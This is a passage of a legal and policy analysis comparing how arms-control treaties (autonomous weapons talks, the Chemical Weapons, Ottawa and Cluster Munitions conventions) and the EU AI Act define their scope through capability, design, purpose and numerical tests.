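The 2026 Geneva text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator's intervention. It drops any reference to what the system was designed to do.

The draft that governments discussed on 31 August 2026 used the word "can" here. Israel asked to replace it with "is designed to", according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that definitions of weapons rest on design because design reflects intended use, and that states should keep to language they had already accepted in the CCW's protocols. India also preferred "designed to", though it would not insist, and noted that this differed from "primarily designed to". China wanted the text to describe these systems as both designed to kill people and able to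 do so.

Norway objected that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". Its delegate said that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, such as an explosion, which users can turn to different ends, and not specifically to kill people. A clause about design intent would have limited the text to anti-personnel systems. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Ireland called the phrase another loophole, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

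By the next morning, the draft no longer included "can" and referred to components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage" a target. The United Kingdom had proposed restoring "can", and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa were among those in favour, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September. Israel and Greece preferred the version without it. But "to identify" can mean "in order to identify", which would have allowed a purpose test again. Three days later the group adopted "is capable of", which avoids this ambiguity.

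The chair, Robert in den Bosch, made a formal statement about the phrase on 4 September, a few hours before the adoption. The only available record is an automatic UN transcript, but its wording on this point is clear. He said that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it. The description does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. He then invited comments, and no delegation disputed the point before the meeting broke off.

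Like the German statement of 1996, this explanation is not part of the text it explains. It is stronger than the German statement because the chair recorded it on behalf of the whole group and because it matches the plain meaning of the words. Germany gave a broad word a narrow meaning, which other states could ignore.

A capability test covers systems that a design test would miss. Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun designed to detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, but the gun can also kill the crew of an aircraft or a small boat. Under China's proposal, a navy could argue that killing people was never the gun's purpose. That argument fails under the adopted phrase, although other parts of the text, about who chooses the target, may still exclude particular uses.

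Norway's delegate saw no harm in covering such guns, because they raise few worries about human control and the description imposes no duties by itself. Pakistan likewise said that the paragraph neither prohibits nor permits anything. In August, the ICRC (2026) had urged governments not to narrow the paragraph, because every later provision builds on it.

The phrase "capable of" also leaves unclear when a capability begins, and neither the paragraph nor the chair's statement settles this. Suppose a drone's software asks an operator to approve each strike, but the manufacturer could remove that step with an update. If capability means what the drone can do as delivered, the description does not cover this drone. If it also includes what the drone could do after a minor change, the description may cover a great many armed drones with a camera and an onboard computer.

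The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the phrase, read literally, could cover individual sensors and computers in a military network simply because they are capable of contributing to an attack. Governments might then have to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war that requires legal review of new weapons. Sari does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether anyone intended it.

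### The general purpose criterion for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, uses both tests, one after the other. Its drafters had little choice, because some chemicals used as weapons also have civilian uses. Chlorine, which killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, disinfects drinking water. Factories use large quantities of phosgene, another First World War gas, to make plastics. Banning all chemicals capable of killing would have shut down much of industry, while banning only those that a government admits are weapons would have been worthless.

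The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its capability, as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. All toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this arrangement the general purpose criterion.

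The clause on types and quantities lets inspectors check a stated purpose against physical evidence. Thiodiglycol is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. A company that claims to make ink should have ink-making equipment, customers who buy ink, and about as much thiodiglycol as its output requires. If it holds fifty times that amount, its stated purpose doesn't justify the stock. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no industrial use, so a government that holds tonnes of it cannot plausibly claim they are for research.

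Because the criterion starts from what a chemical does, it applies to substances that were unknown when the convention was drafted. The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was not on these lists. It was still a chemical weapon under the convention, and the parties added that family of agents to the schedules the following year.

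The weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention is its list of permitted purposes, which includes law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and well over a hundred hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether this counted as law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's parties decided by vote that spraying such chemicals into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes.

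### Labels, evidence and ordinary equipment

Critics of purpose tests usually complain that a manufacturer can avoid them with a label. This danger is real, and it is greater when the product's design doesn't show its purpose. Anti-vehicle mines need far more pressure than anti-personnel mines, so a court won't believe a manufacturer who claims that a mine that goes off under a five-kilogram load was designed for tanks. "Designed to" works fairly well for such a device because the design is visible in the fuse, but it works badly for a drone with a camera, which may look the same whether its makers had vehicles or people in mind.

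Capability is easier to prove than intent, since an inspector can test a weapon at a range without knowing what anyone intended. But a capability test also covers ordinary equipment. India told the United Nations meeting that the components of autonomous weapons have more peaceful uses than military ones, and that the text should not hold back civilian research. Some capabilities also appear only after much effort, so a finding that a system cannot do something may mean only that nobody has tried hard enough.

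The effect of this overreach depends on the legal consequences of being covered. The laser protocol bans the weapons it defines, so a capability test would have outlawed every rangefinder. The Geneva paragraph imposes no duties, and its breadth has burdened governments little so far. Norway argued for starting with a broad definition, saying that narrowing it later is easier than widening it. But a broad definition may deter states from joining once it carries duties. Ukraine reminded the same meeting that an instrument's effectiveness will depend on whether states are ready to accept it.

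The laser protocol is some evidence for the modest approach. Its wording has many gaps, yet the ban has held. That may be partly because armies could do most of what they needed with other lasers, whereas they would not have similar substitutes for autonomous weapons.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose. An annex lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, and a system is generally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of them. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation.

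The AI Act's test is weaker than "designed to" in the mine treaties. A government can take a mine apart to look for evidence of what it was designed for, but the AI Act relies on what the provider has written. Suppose two companies sell identical software that scores how well one document matches another. The first advertises it for comparing applicants' CVs with job descriptions. The second describes it as a tool for searching archives and rules out recruitment in its instructions. Only the first product is high-risk. Sales materials are part of the definition, so an advertisement showing a recruiter using the software could make the second product high-risk too. But if its documents are consistent, the second company can keep its product out of the high-risk class without changing the software.

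The purpose test suited the products that the European Commission had in mind when it proposed the Act in April 2021, such as software for marking exams or assessing loan applications. It missed general-purpose models, because their developers have no particular use in mind and customers find the uses. OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, the year before, and it could write and answer questions on almost any subject. If a small company had built a recruitment product with such a model, the duties would have fallen on that company, even though only the developer knew how it had trained the model and on what data.

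Governments and legislators proposed several fixes. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states meet, proposed a clause under which putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. A year later the Council took nearly the opposite position. It would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes, which is a capability test. Providers could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith. ChatGPT appeared within days of that decision, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of "foundation models".

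The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines by capability. Such a model "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer sells it. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which are identified partly by training compute, have further duties. The high-risk rules still depend on intended purpose, so a developer may have to meet all the duties for general-purpose models even if its chatbot is not classed as high-risk.

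The Act's rule for users who change a product's purpose resembles the Canadian word "altered". Under Article 25, anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A disclaimer therefore keeps the original company's product out of the high-risk class and frees the company from having to help a customer who puts it there. The Act has no equivalent of the clause on types and quantities that would let a regulator check whether a disclaimer fits the product's features and the company's customers. Such a clause would be harder to write for software, since one copy of a model can serve any number of purposes.

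### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose a manager pastes 300 job applications into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. The developer built the chatbot for writing, programming and answering questions, and its documents do not mention hiring. The table applies each wording to an imaginary law on software that ranks job applicants. In the last column, the developer has also added a small feature for comparing candidates.

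| Wording | General chatbot | Chatbot with a recruitment feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Specifically designed", as the only function or one of several | Outside | Covered |
| "Primarily designed" | Outside | Outside, because ranking is a minor function |
| "Designed" | Outside | Covered |
| "Designed, altered or intended" | Covered once the manager means to rank applicants with it | Covered |
| "Capable of" | Covered from the day of release | Covered |
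| General purpose criterion | Covered, unless the holder has another purpose and the set-up fits it | Covered, unless the holder has another purpose and the set-up fits it |
| "Intended purpose" (EU AI Act) | Outside for the developer; the manager's firm may become a provider | Covered if the developer's documents present it for recruitment |

The "capable of" row covers the manager's conduct, but also every other general chatbot, including those nobody uses for hiring. It would probably cover spreadsheets too, since a spreadsheet can sort applicants by exam results. A law with that wording could reasonably require a warning notice, but not an audit of every product.

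"Designed, altered or intended" is a closer fit, because the duty arises when someone decides to rank people. But the duty falls on the manager, who cannot find out whether the model treats applicants fairly. A law that used the general purpose criterion could also reach the developer. If the developer said that its chatbot was only for drafting letters, a regulator could check whether it was selling thousands of accounts to recruitment agencies.

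The hardest question under the AI Act is whether the manager has modified the chatbot's intended purpose just by pasting in the applications. If so, the firm has a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, for a model it cannot inspect. If not, the high-risk rules apply to nobody, even though the chatbot has ranked 300 people. The developer still has duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, but none requires it to test whether the chatbot is fair to job applicants.

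## Exceptions for particular weapons and uses

When a definition covers something governments want to keep, drafters can add an exception for that thing alone. The Ottawa negotiators did this for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. The EU AI Act has exceptions for software that does minor tasks and for military and national security uses. How much an exception covers depends on its wording, who decides whether it applies, and whether anyone else can check that decision.

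### Anti-handling devices and the word "intentionally"

An enemy soldier on foot could usually walk up to an anti-vehicle mine and lift it out of the way, so armies add anti-handling devices to some of these mines. A simple one is a spring-loaded switch beneath the mine, which the mine's weight holds down until somebody lifts it. That person then sets off the mine, so without an exception in the convention, a government might have to count it as an anti-personnel mine. Under the second sentence of Article 2(1), however, anti-vehicle mines with such devices "are not considered anti-personnel mines as a result of being so equipped". The convention still bans a mine if its main fuse is also designed to react to a person.

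Article 2(3) defines an anti-handling device as a device that is intended to protect a mine and is "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine". It must also activate when someone tries "to tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine".

The word "intentionally" came from Norway, according to Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, which includes a day-by-day account of the Oslo talks by Stephen Goose, a delegate of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The draft exception covered only devices that react to tampering. On 4 September 1997 the United Kingdom proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have widened it to devices that go off when somebody stumbles against the mine. Norway asked for "intentionally" before "disturb". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the Organisation of African Unity) supported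 Norway, and the British accepted the word the next day. Its supporters said it would establish that a vehicle mine that explodes after an innocent act is an anti-personnel mine. Maslen and Herby, who were both at Oslo for the ICRC, call this the "doctrine of the innocent act" in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998).

The word "intentionally" narrows the definition less than its supporters hoped. A switch cannot detect intention, and a child who trips over a mine may tilt it as far as a soldier who prises it up. Canada did not accept that every anti-handling device would react to accidents, according to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), and a device that fires only when someone lifts the mine clear of the ground supports Canada's view. But the definition does not require a device to react only to deliberate disturbance.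 A device that also reacts to accidents still activates when someone disturbs the mine on purpose, so a literal reader could call it an anti-handling device.

A mine whose device is too sensitive loses the exception, but that alone does not make it an anti-personnel mine. It must still meet the first sentence of Article 2(1), which covers mines "designed" to be exploded by a person. The negotiators seem to have thought that losing the exception was enough. According to Goose, Australia asked the conference on 8 September to recognise a clear consensus that the convention banned vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, and nobody objected. Goose's organisation wanted that reading, so the account is not neutral. In any case, the negotiators did not write this understanding into the text.

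### The American mixed systems at Oslo

The United States wanted a much larger exception. Its air-dropped Gator system and its Volcano system, launched from trucks or helicopters, scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The anti-personnel mines, which throw out tripwires, are meant to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path through the anti-tank mines on foot. American forces had used Gator to protect their flanks in the 1991 Gulf War.

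The American delegation proposed an exception for anti-personnel mines in mixed systems. It also tried to get the same result by adding the words "or near" to the definition of an anti-handling device, so that the device would not have to touch the mine it protected. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, this would have saved three American systems. An anti-personnel mine with its own tripwires, lying some metres from the nearest anti-tank mine, would have counted as an anti-handling device. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", as Velin (1997) reported in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997), a fact sheet from the last days of the talks, already called such mines anti-handling devices.

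The United States told the working group on definitions that its mines were less dangerous to civilians than the vehicle mines the convention was going to allow, which had anti-handling devices and could stay live for decades. The American mines self-destructed after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and any that failed to do so would become inert within 90 days as their batteries ran down. The White House reported that of 32,000 anti-personnel mines tested, only one had failed to self-destruct on time, and it was off by an hour. If the harm is lasting contamination, the Americans were probably right, provided the mines worked as well in war as in tests.

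But an anti-handling device endangers people who disturb a particular mine, whereas a tripwire endangers anyone who walks past. "Near" also has no fixed limit. An army could have put a few anti-tank mines in the middle of an ordinary anti-personnel minefield and called the rest anti-handling devices.

The proposal also faced political objections. Analysts told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, that the drafters were reluctant to exempt an expensive, mainly American weapon while banning cheap mines that poor countries could make. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. Velin reported that delegates also doubted that any concession to Washington would bring in Russia or China. The chair never called a vote. The United States had also asked for an exception for Korea and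 later for a nine-year delay, and it withdrew when those requests failed too.

President Clinton complained on 17 September that the treaty had an explicit exception for anti-tank mines "written in such a way that doesn't cover ours" (*Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, 1997). He was right about the wording, which covered anti-handling devices attached to the mine, as other countries' devices were. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the treaty had "no exceptions and no loopholes", but the ICBL, which had campaigned for it, called the sentence on anti-handling devices the treaty's major weakness.

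### Vehicle mines that a person can set off

The longest argument since Oslo has been about the main fuses of vehicle mines. Some of these fuses, including tripwires, tilt rods and break wires (which fire the mine when snapped), react to very little force. German experts wrote in 2003 that a pull of one to four kilograms would set off a tripwire, and that nobody could design a break wire or tilt rod that a person would not set off. Other vehicle mines have pressure plates that react to less than 150 kilograms, or magnetic sensors that may react when somebody moves the mine.

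Many governments interpret the ban according to a mine's effect, so they treat a mine as an anti-personnel mine if a person can easily set it off by accident. Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006) counted 24 states that take this view, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa. The ICRC and the ICBL agree. Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom held that the convention does not apply to vehicle mines, whatever their fuses.

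In statements collected in the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), France said that defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design went against international law. The United Kingdom accepted that a mine is banned if it is designed even partly to be set off by a person. But it refused to read "designed to" as "capable of", because human contact could set off almost any munition in some rare circumstance. It also said that nobody had shown that sensitive fuses cause a significant humanitarian problem.

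The ICRC replied that if a mine goes off easily when a person touches it, that results from its design, whatever its maker intended or its label says. It also thought the other reading absurd, because that reading would ban killing a person with a small charge but permit doing so with a much larger one. New Zealand conceded that the design argument had some basis in the literal wording, but said it would let states lay overly sensitive mines and defend them as vehicle mines.

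The ICRC has the better case on tilt rods and tripwires. Someone who chooses a fuse that reacts to a two-kilogram push knows that people will set it off, even if the aim is to stop tanks. The British objection works against "capable of" but not against the ICRC's narrower phrase, "easily detonated". But the word "easily" does not appear in the convention. Zambia's 2003 act deals with this problem by treating a mine as anti-personnel if a tripwire, a break wire or a weight under 150 kilograms can set it off.

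Magnetic fuses are harder to classify. In March 2026 Iranian state media reported that aircraft had dropped small "explosive packages" near Shiraz, that some had exploded after people handled them, and that several people had died. Experts who saw pictures of the packages identified them as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank part of the Gator system, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. American commanders declined to comment. The mine is designed to explode when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field, but an analyst told Bellingcat, in *Evidence Points to US Scattering Mines over Iranian Village*, that it will also go off "if subjected to significant movement". The convention does not bind the United States, but a party to it would find the case hard to classify, because a villager who picks up a strange metal can disturbs it intentionally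 but may not know it is a mine.

### What governments did with the mines

States' practice has not closely followed their legal positions. The United Kingdom rejected the effect reading, yet told the CCW that it found tripwires, break wires and tilt rods unacceptable on anti-tank mines. France destroyed some pressure-release and tension-release fuses. Sweden did not commit itself to a legal position, but in 2001 it forbade its soldiers to take one type of vehicle mine out of storage without removing the tripwires.

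Hungary withdrew 400,000 mines with tilt rods from service and had destroyed 40,000 of them by the end of 2003. Slovakia began destroying 8,954 and kept 100 for training and research. But Croatia kept its TMRP-6 mines, whose tilt rods react to between 1.3 and 1.7 kilograms. Slovenia had 8,228 mines of the same model with both a pressure fuse and a tilt rod, although its government said that the convention bans vehicle mines whose fuses make them work as anti-personnel mines. Its officials said that troops attach the rod only when they expect tanks. The Czech Republic did not regard a tripwire on a vehicle mine as a violation, and a Czech company offered such mines for sale.

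Some of this disarmament was possible because governments did not have to settle the law first. At an ICRC meeting in March 2001, technical experts recommended that states stop using tripwires, break wires and tilt rods on vehicle mines and set a minimum pressure for the rest. The practices were voluntary, which the Netherlands saw as an advantage. A government could give up a fuse without admitting that it had been illegal, but it could also keep the fuse. By 2005, some parties were keeping and exporting mines that others had destroyed as anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005).

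### Minor tasks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers some trivial software. A program that finds duplicate job applications is used in recruitment, but it hardly needs the same controls as one that chooses whom to interview. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions.

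- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding those duplicates.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
- It looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace the human assessment.
- It does a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing files before someone assesses them.

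All four conditions depend on what the system is intended to do, so whether a system meets them again depends largely on how its provider describes it. The last condition is the easiest to apply too broadly. Suppose a program scores 300 applicants and passes the top 20 to a manager. Its provider could call this preparation because the manager makes the final choice, even though the program has already rejected 280 people.

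The Act covers this example with an exception to the exception. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or behaviour. The scoring program does this, but a program that only copies each applicant's qualifications into a table probably does not. A program that hides every application without a certain certificate is harder to classify, because it evaluates very little but can still rule an applicant out.

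The profiling clause is better drafted than the Ottawa Convention's "intentionally". Under the convention, a mine with a sensitive anti-handling device loses its exception, but governments can still argue over whether the mine is anti-personnel. The profiling clause states the result outright, so a provider whose system profiles people cannot then argue that the risk is small.

### The 2026 change to registration

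The provider decides whether Article 6(3) applies and does not need anyone's approval. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and give them to any national authority that asks for them. Under the 2024 text, it must also register the system in an EU database that the public can search.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish this registration. It reasoned that exempted systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden" (reproduced in Fernández Hernández, *Modificacion del RIA*, 2025). This argument is circular, because registration exists partly so that others can check whether a provider was right to conclude that its system poses no significant risk.

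The European Parliament and the Council both restored the duty to register. The final text keeps registration but simplifies the information that providers must enter, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), and providers must still document their assessment. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amendments, in force by the end of July, also postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody will know for some time how many providers rely on the exception. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which coincided with the final text according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026).

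### Military and national security uses

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law includes the general rules of war, but so far it has no binding rules specific to autonomous weapons.

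The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under the preamble, a company that sells the same face recognition system to an army and a police force must meet the Act's requirements for the police version. If an army buys a civilian product and uses it for military purposes, the Act does not apply to that use.

Problems arise when a system changes hands or a single agency has several jobs. Suppose a contractor builds a camera network for military bases, and the army later lends it to the police for a football match. The Act covers the police use, and its preamble makes the police responsible for compliance. But the contractor built the network without the documents and tests that the Act requires, and the police may be unable to produce them afterwards.

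An interior ministry could also describe the monitoring of a protest as counter-terrorism. If that counts as national security, which the AI Act does not define, the Act does not apply. The same monitoring for ordinary law enforcement would face some of the Act's strictest rules. In a 2020 case about stored phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A court may apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, but someone would first have to find out that the system exists.

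South Korea's AI law also excludes systems for defence and national security, but leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which. Civil society groups compared the Korean and European laws and discussed security exceptions at a side event during the autonomous weapons talks on 1 September 2026, according to UNODA's page on the meeting (2026).

### Who decides and who can check

In all these cases, the party that benefits from an exception is the first to decide whether it applies. The rules differ much more in what they let outsiders find out.

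| Exception | Who decides first | What it must disclose | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa: vehicle mines with anti-handling devices | The state that owns them | Nothing | Other parties, through a request for clarification or a fact-finding mission |
| Ottawa: mines kept for training | The state that owns them | Types and quantities, every year | The same |
| AI Act, Article 6(3): minor tasks | The provider | An entry in the EU database, and its assessment on request | National authorities |
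| AI Act, Article 2(3): military and national security | The seller or user | Nothing under the Act | Courts, if a case reaches them |

The Ottawa Convention's annual reports cover only anti-personnel mines. A state that classifies a tilt-rod mine as a vehicle mine therefore leaves it out, and the other parties may never learn of a classification they could dispute. A Slovak defence official told researchers in 2001 that the treaty did not oblige any state to provide information on vehicle mines. Landmine Monitor had asked for the reports to include vehicle mines with prohibited anti-handling devices, but that would not have helped much, because a government that considers its devices lawful would have nothing to report.

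The AI Act's register avoids this problem because a provider must register a system that it believes is exempt. A national authority that doubts the claim can evaluate the system, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. But the register contains only what providers choose to enter. A company that decides its software was never on the high-risk list does not need the Article 6(3) exemption, so it has nothing to register.

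## Numbers in definitions: failure rates, weights and training compute

Numerical limits spare drafters some disputes about purpose. Governments have argued for more than twenty years over whether a tilt rod turns a vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine, and they are unlikely to argue that long over whether a munition weighs more than four kilograms. But someone has to do the measuring, and the number chosen may have little to do with the harm.

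### Mines that destroy themselves

Aircraft and artillery can scatter mines across land that no soldier has visited or fenced. Amended Protocol II allows this for anti-personnel mines only if the mines stop working by themselves. The Technical Annex to *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) requires each mine to have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up, and a back-up self-deactivation feature, which disables it when a part it needs, usually the battery, runs out for good.

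Under the annex, the maker must design and build the mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up included, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them arm themselves, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain intact on day 30 and up to 10 to still be able to kill someone on day 120. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of those that remain, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. This calculation assumes that the two devices fail independently. If severe cold causes faults in both, more mines will remain dangerous than separate tests of the devices suggest.

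The other 990 mines are inert but still contain explosive. A deminer cannot tell them from the 10 live ones, so has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous. The annex's failure rate also covers only "activated" mines, so it excludes mines that never armed themselves, although they too stay in the ground.

The best-known field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, before these limits existed. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, most of them anti-tank mines. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of the Kuwaiti battlefield had found nearly 2,000 that had failed to self-destruct. In the tests that the White House cited in 1997, one anti-personnel mine in 32,000 failed to self-destruct on time, a rate at which about four of the 118,000 would have failed.

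The mines the contractor found were 1.7% of all those scattered in the war, but they came from only one sector, so the true failure rate was probably higher. The mines did far worse than in tests, but their failure rate may still have been below the 10% limit, which even a mediocre mechanism can meet. The count also doesn't show how many of the mines found could still explode, which the 120-day limit restricts.

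A government complies with the annex by designing and building its mines to the required figures. The annex prescribes no test, so the government chooses the soil, temperature and battery age for any test it runs. Checking the failure rates takes thousands of mines and four months. The annex's rule on metal detection is much easier to check. An anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as a single eight-gram lump of iron, and anyone with a mine and a detector can test that in a minute.

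States with older stocks could postpone complying with the self-destruction rules for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, which meant until December 2007 at the latest. Verdragenbank records that Belarus chose to do this when it joined in 2004.

### Cluster munitions and the 1% failure rate

During the Oslo Process, some governments wanted to keep any cluster munition whose submunitions failed no more than 1% of the time. Their main example was the Israeli M85, a bomblet of about 300 grams with a self-destruct fuse. About 1% of M85s had failed in tests, and Britain had bought shells that each held 49 of them.

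Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006, and clearance teams could count those left unexploded. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), by Norwegian and British weapons specialists, estimated that about 10% had failed. At that rate, a hundred British-type shells would leave 490 live bomblets, compared with 49 at a 1% failure rate. The study badly weakened the case for using a percentage in the definition, because the M85 was supposed to be a model of reliability.

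The negotiators in Dublin settled on physical features instead. The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a cluster munition as a munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) excludes any munition that meets all five of its conditions.

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
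- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check the first two criteria with one munition and a scale. The inspector can also see whether it has the electronics, but not how often they work. The M85 would fail on both its weight and its fuse, which burns down and has no electronics.

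States that stayed with the CCW tried percentages again in a 2011 draft protocol. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed newer ones that had a safeguard such as self-destruction or left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Many parties to the 2008 ban objected that this would legalize weapons they had just banned, and the talks failed that November.

### BONUS, SMArt 155 and the CBU-105

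BONUS, a French and Swedish artillery shell, releases two submunitions high above the battlefield. They spin as they fall and sweep the ground with infrared and laser sensors. When the readings match an armoured vehicle, a submunition fires a metal slug through the roof. If it finds no target, it destroys itself. The German SMArt 155 works much the same way, but its two submunitions hang from parachutes and also carry radar.

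The American CBU-105 bomb releases ten canisters. Each canister ejects four discs with sensors, called skeets, and each skeet searches for a separate vehicle.

| Condition | BONUS | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| More than 4 kg each | About 6.5 kg | Yes | About 3.4 kg |
| Detects and engages a single target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
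| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Banned |

The result for the CBU-105 depends on counting the skeets, not the canisters, as submunitions. A canister weighs about 29 kilograms, so if the canisters counted, the bomb would fall outside the convention's definition, which covers submunitions under 20 kilograms. The convention rules this out by defining an explosive submunition as one that works by detonating an explosive charge, whereas the canister only carries the skeets.

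The United States, which took no part in the Oslo Process, judged the same bomb by a percentage. Its export law allowed sales of cluster munitions only if they left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, and it sold the CBU-105 to Saudi Arabia on that basis. In 2015 Human Rights Watch found canisters in Yemen that had landed with skeets still attached. Each bomb carries 40 skeets, four to a canister, so one such canister leaves 10% of them unexploded. Outsiders would still find it hard to hold a seller to an average, because nobody knows how many bombs worked properly and the finds therefore don't prove that the average was above 1%.

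The first condition of the convention's exception is that a munition "contains" fewer than ten submunitions, but Canada's implementing act, as Justice Canada publishes it, requires that it be "designed to contain fewer than 10". An army could load nine heavy, sensor-guided submunitions into a bomb with room for twelve and argue that it met the convention's wording, but the bomb would not meet the wording of Canada's act.

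### Sensors as a condition of staying legal

Under the cluster munitions convention, the ability to find a target helps keep a weapon lawful. Without sensors, BONUS would be a banned cluster munition, because its two 6.5-kilogram submunitions would still meet the basic definition. Critics of autonomous weapons object to much the same ability, because no person approves the particular vehicle that the submunition hits.

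Germany and other supporters of the exception argued that these weapons do not cause the harm that made cluster munitions notorious. The convention sets conditions for the exception "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". One American M26 rocket scattered 644 bomblets, while a BONUS shell releases two submunitions that each attack one vehicle or destroy themselves. An army without such shells might fire many more ordinary ones at the same column of tanks.

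The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the ban, wanted governments to prove that any weapon they kept would not harm civilians as the banned ones did. In 2008 there was little combat evidence on this question, and the M85 had just shown that manufacturers' figures could be unreliable. Critics also complained that the exception favoured rich countries, which could afford sensors, over poor ones, whose cheaper stocks became illegal.

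The wording supports another of the critics' worries, because a submunition must be designed to engage "a single target object", but the object need not be military. A submunition that attacked any vehicle with a warm engine would meet this condition. The makers of BONUS and SMArt 155 chose to make them more selective than Article 2 requires.

The exception is soundly drafted for limiting the number of unexploded bomblets left in fields. Two heavy submunitions leave far fewer than 644 light ones, even if their electronics fail more often than the maker expects. But if the aim is to prevent killing without a human decision, the exception is a loophole, though few of the negotiators in 2008 were thinking about that.

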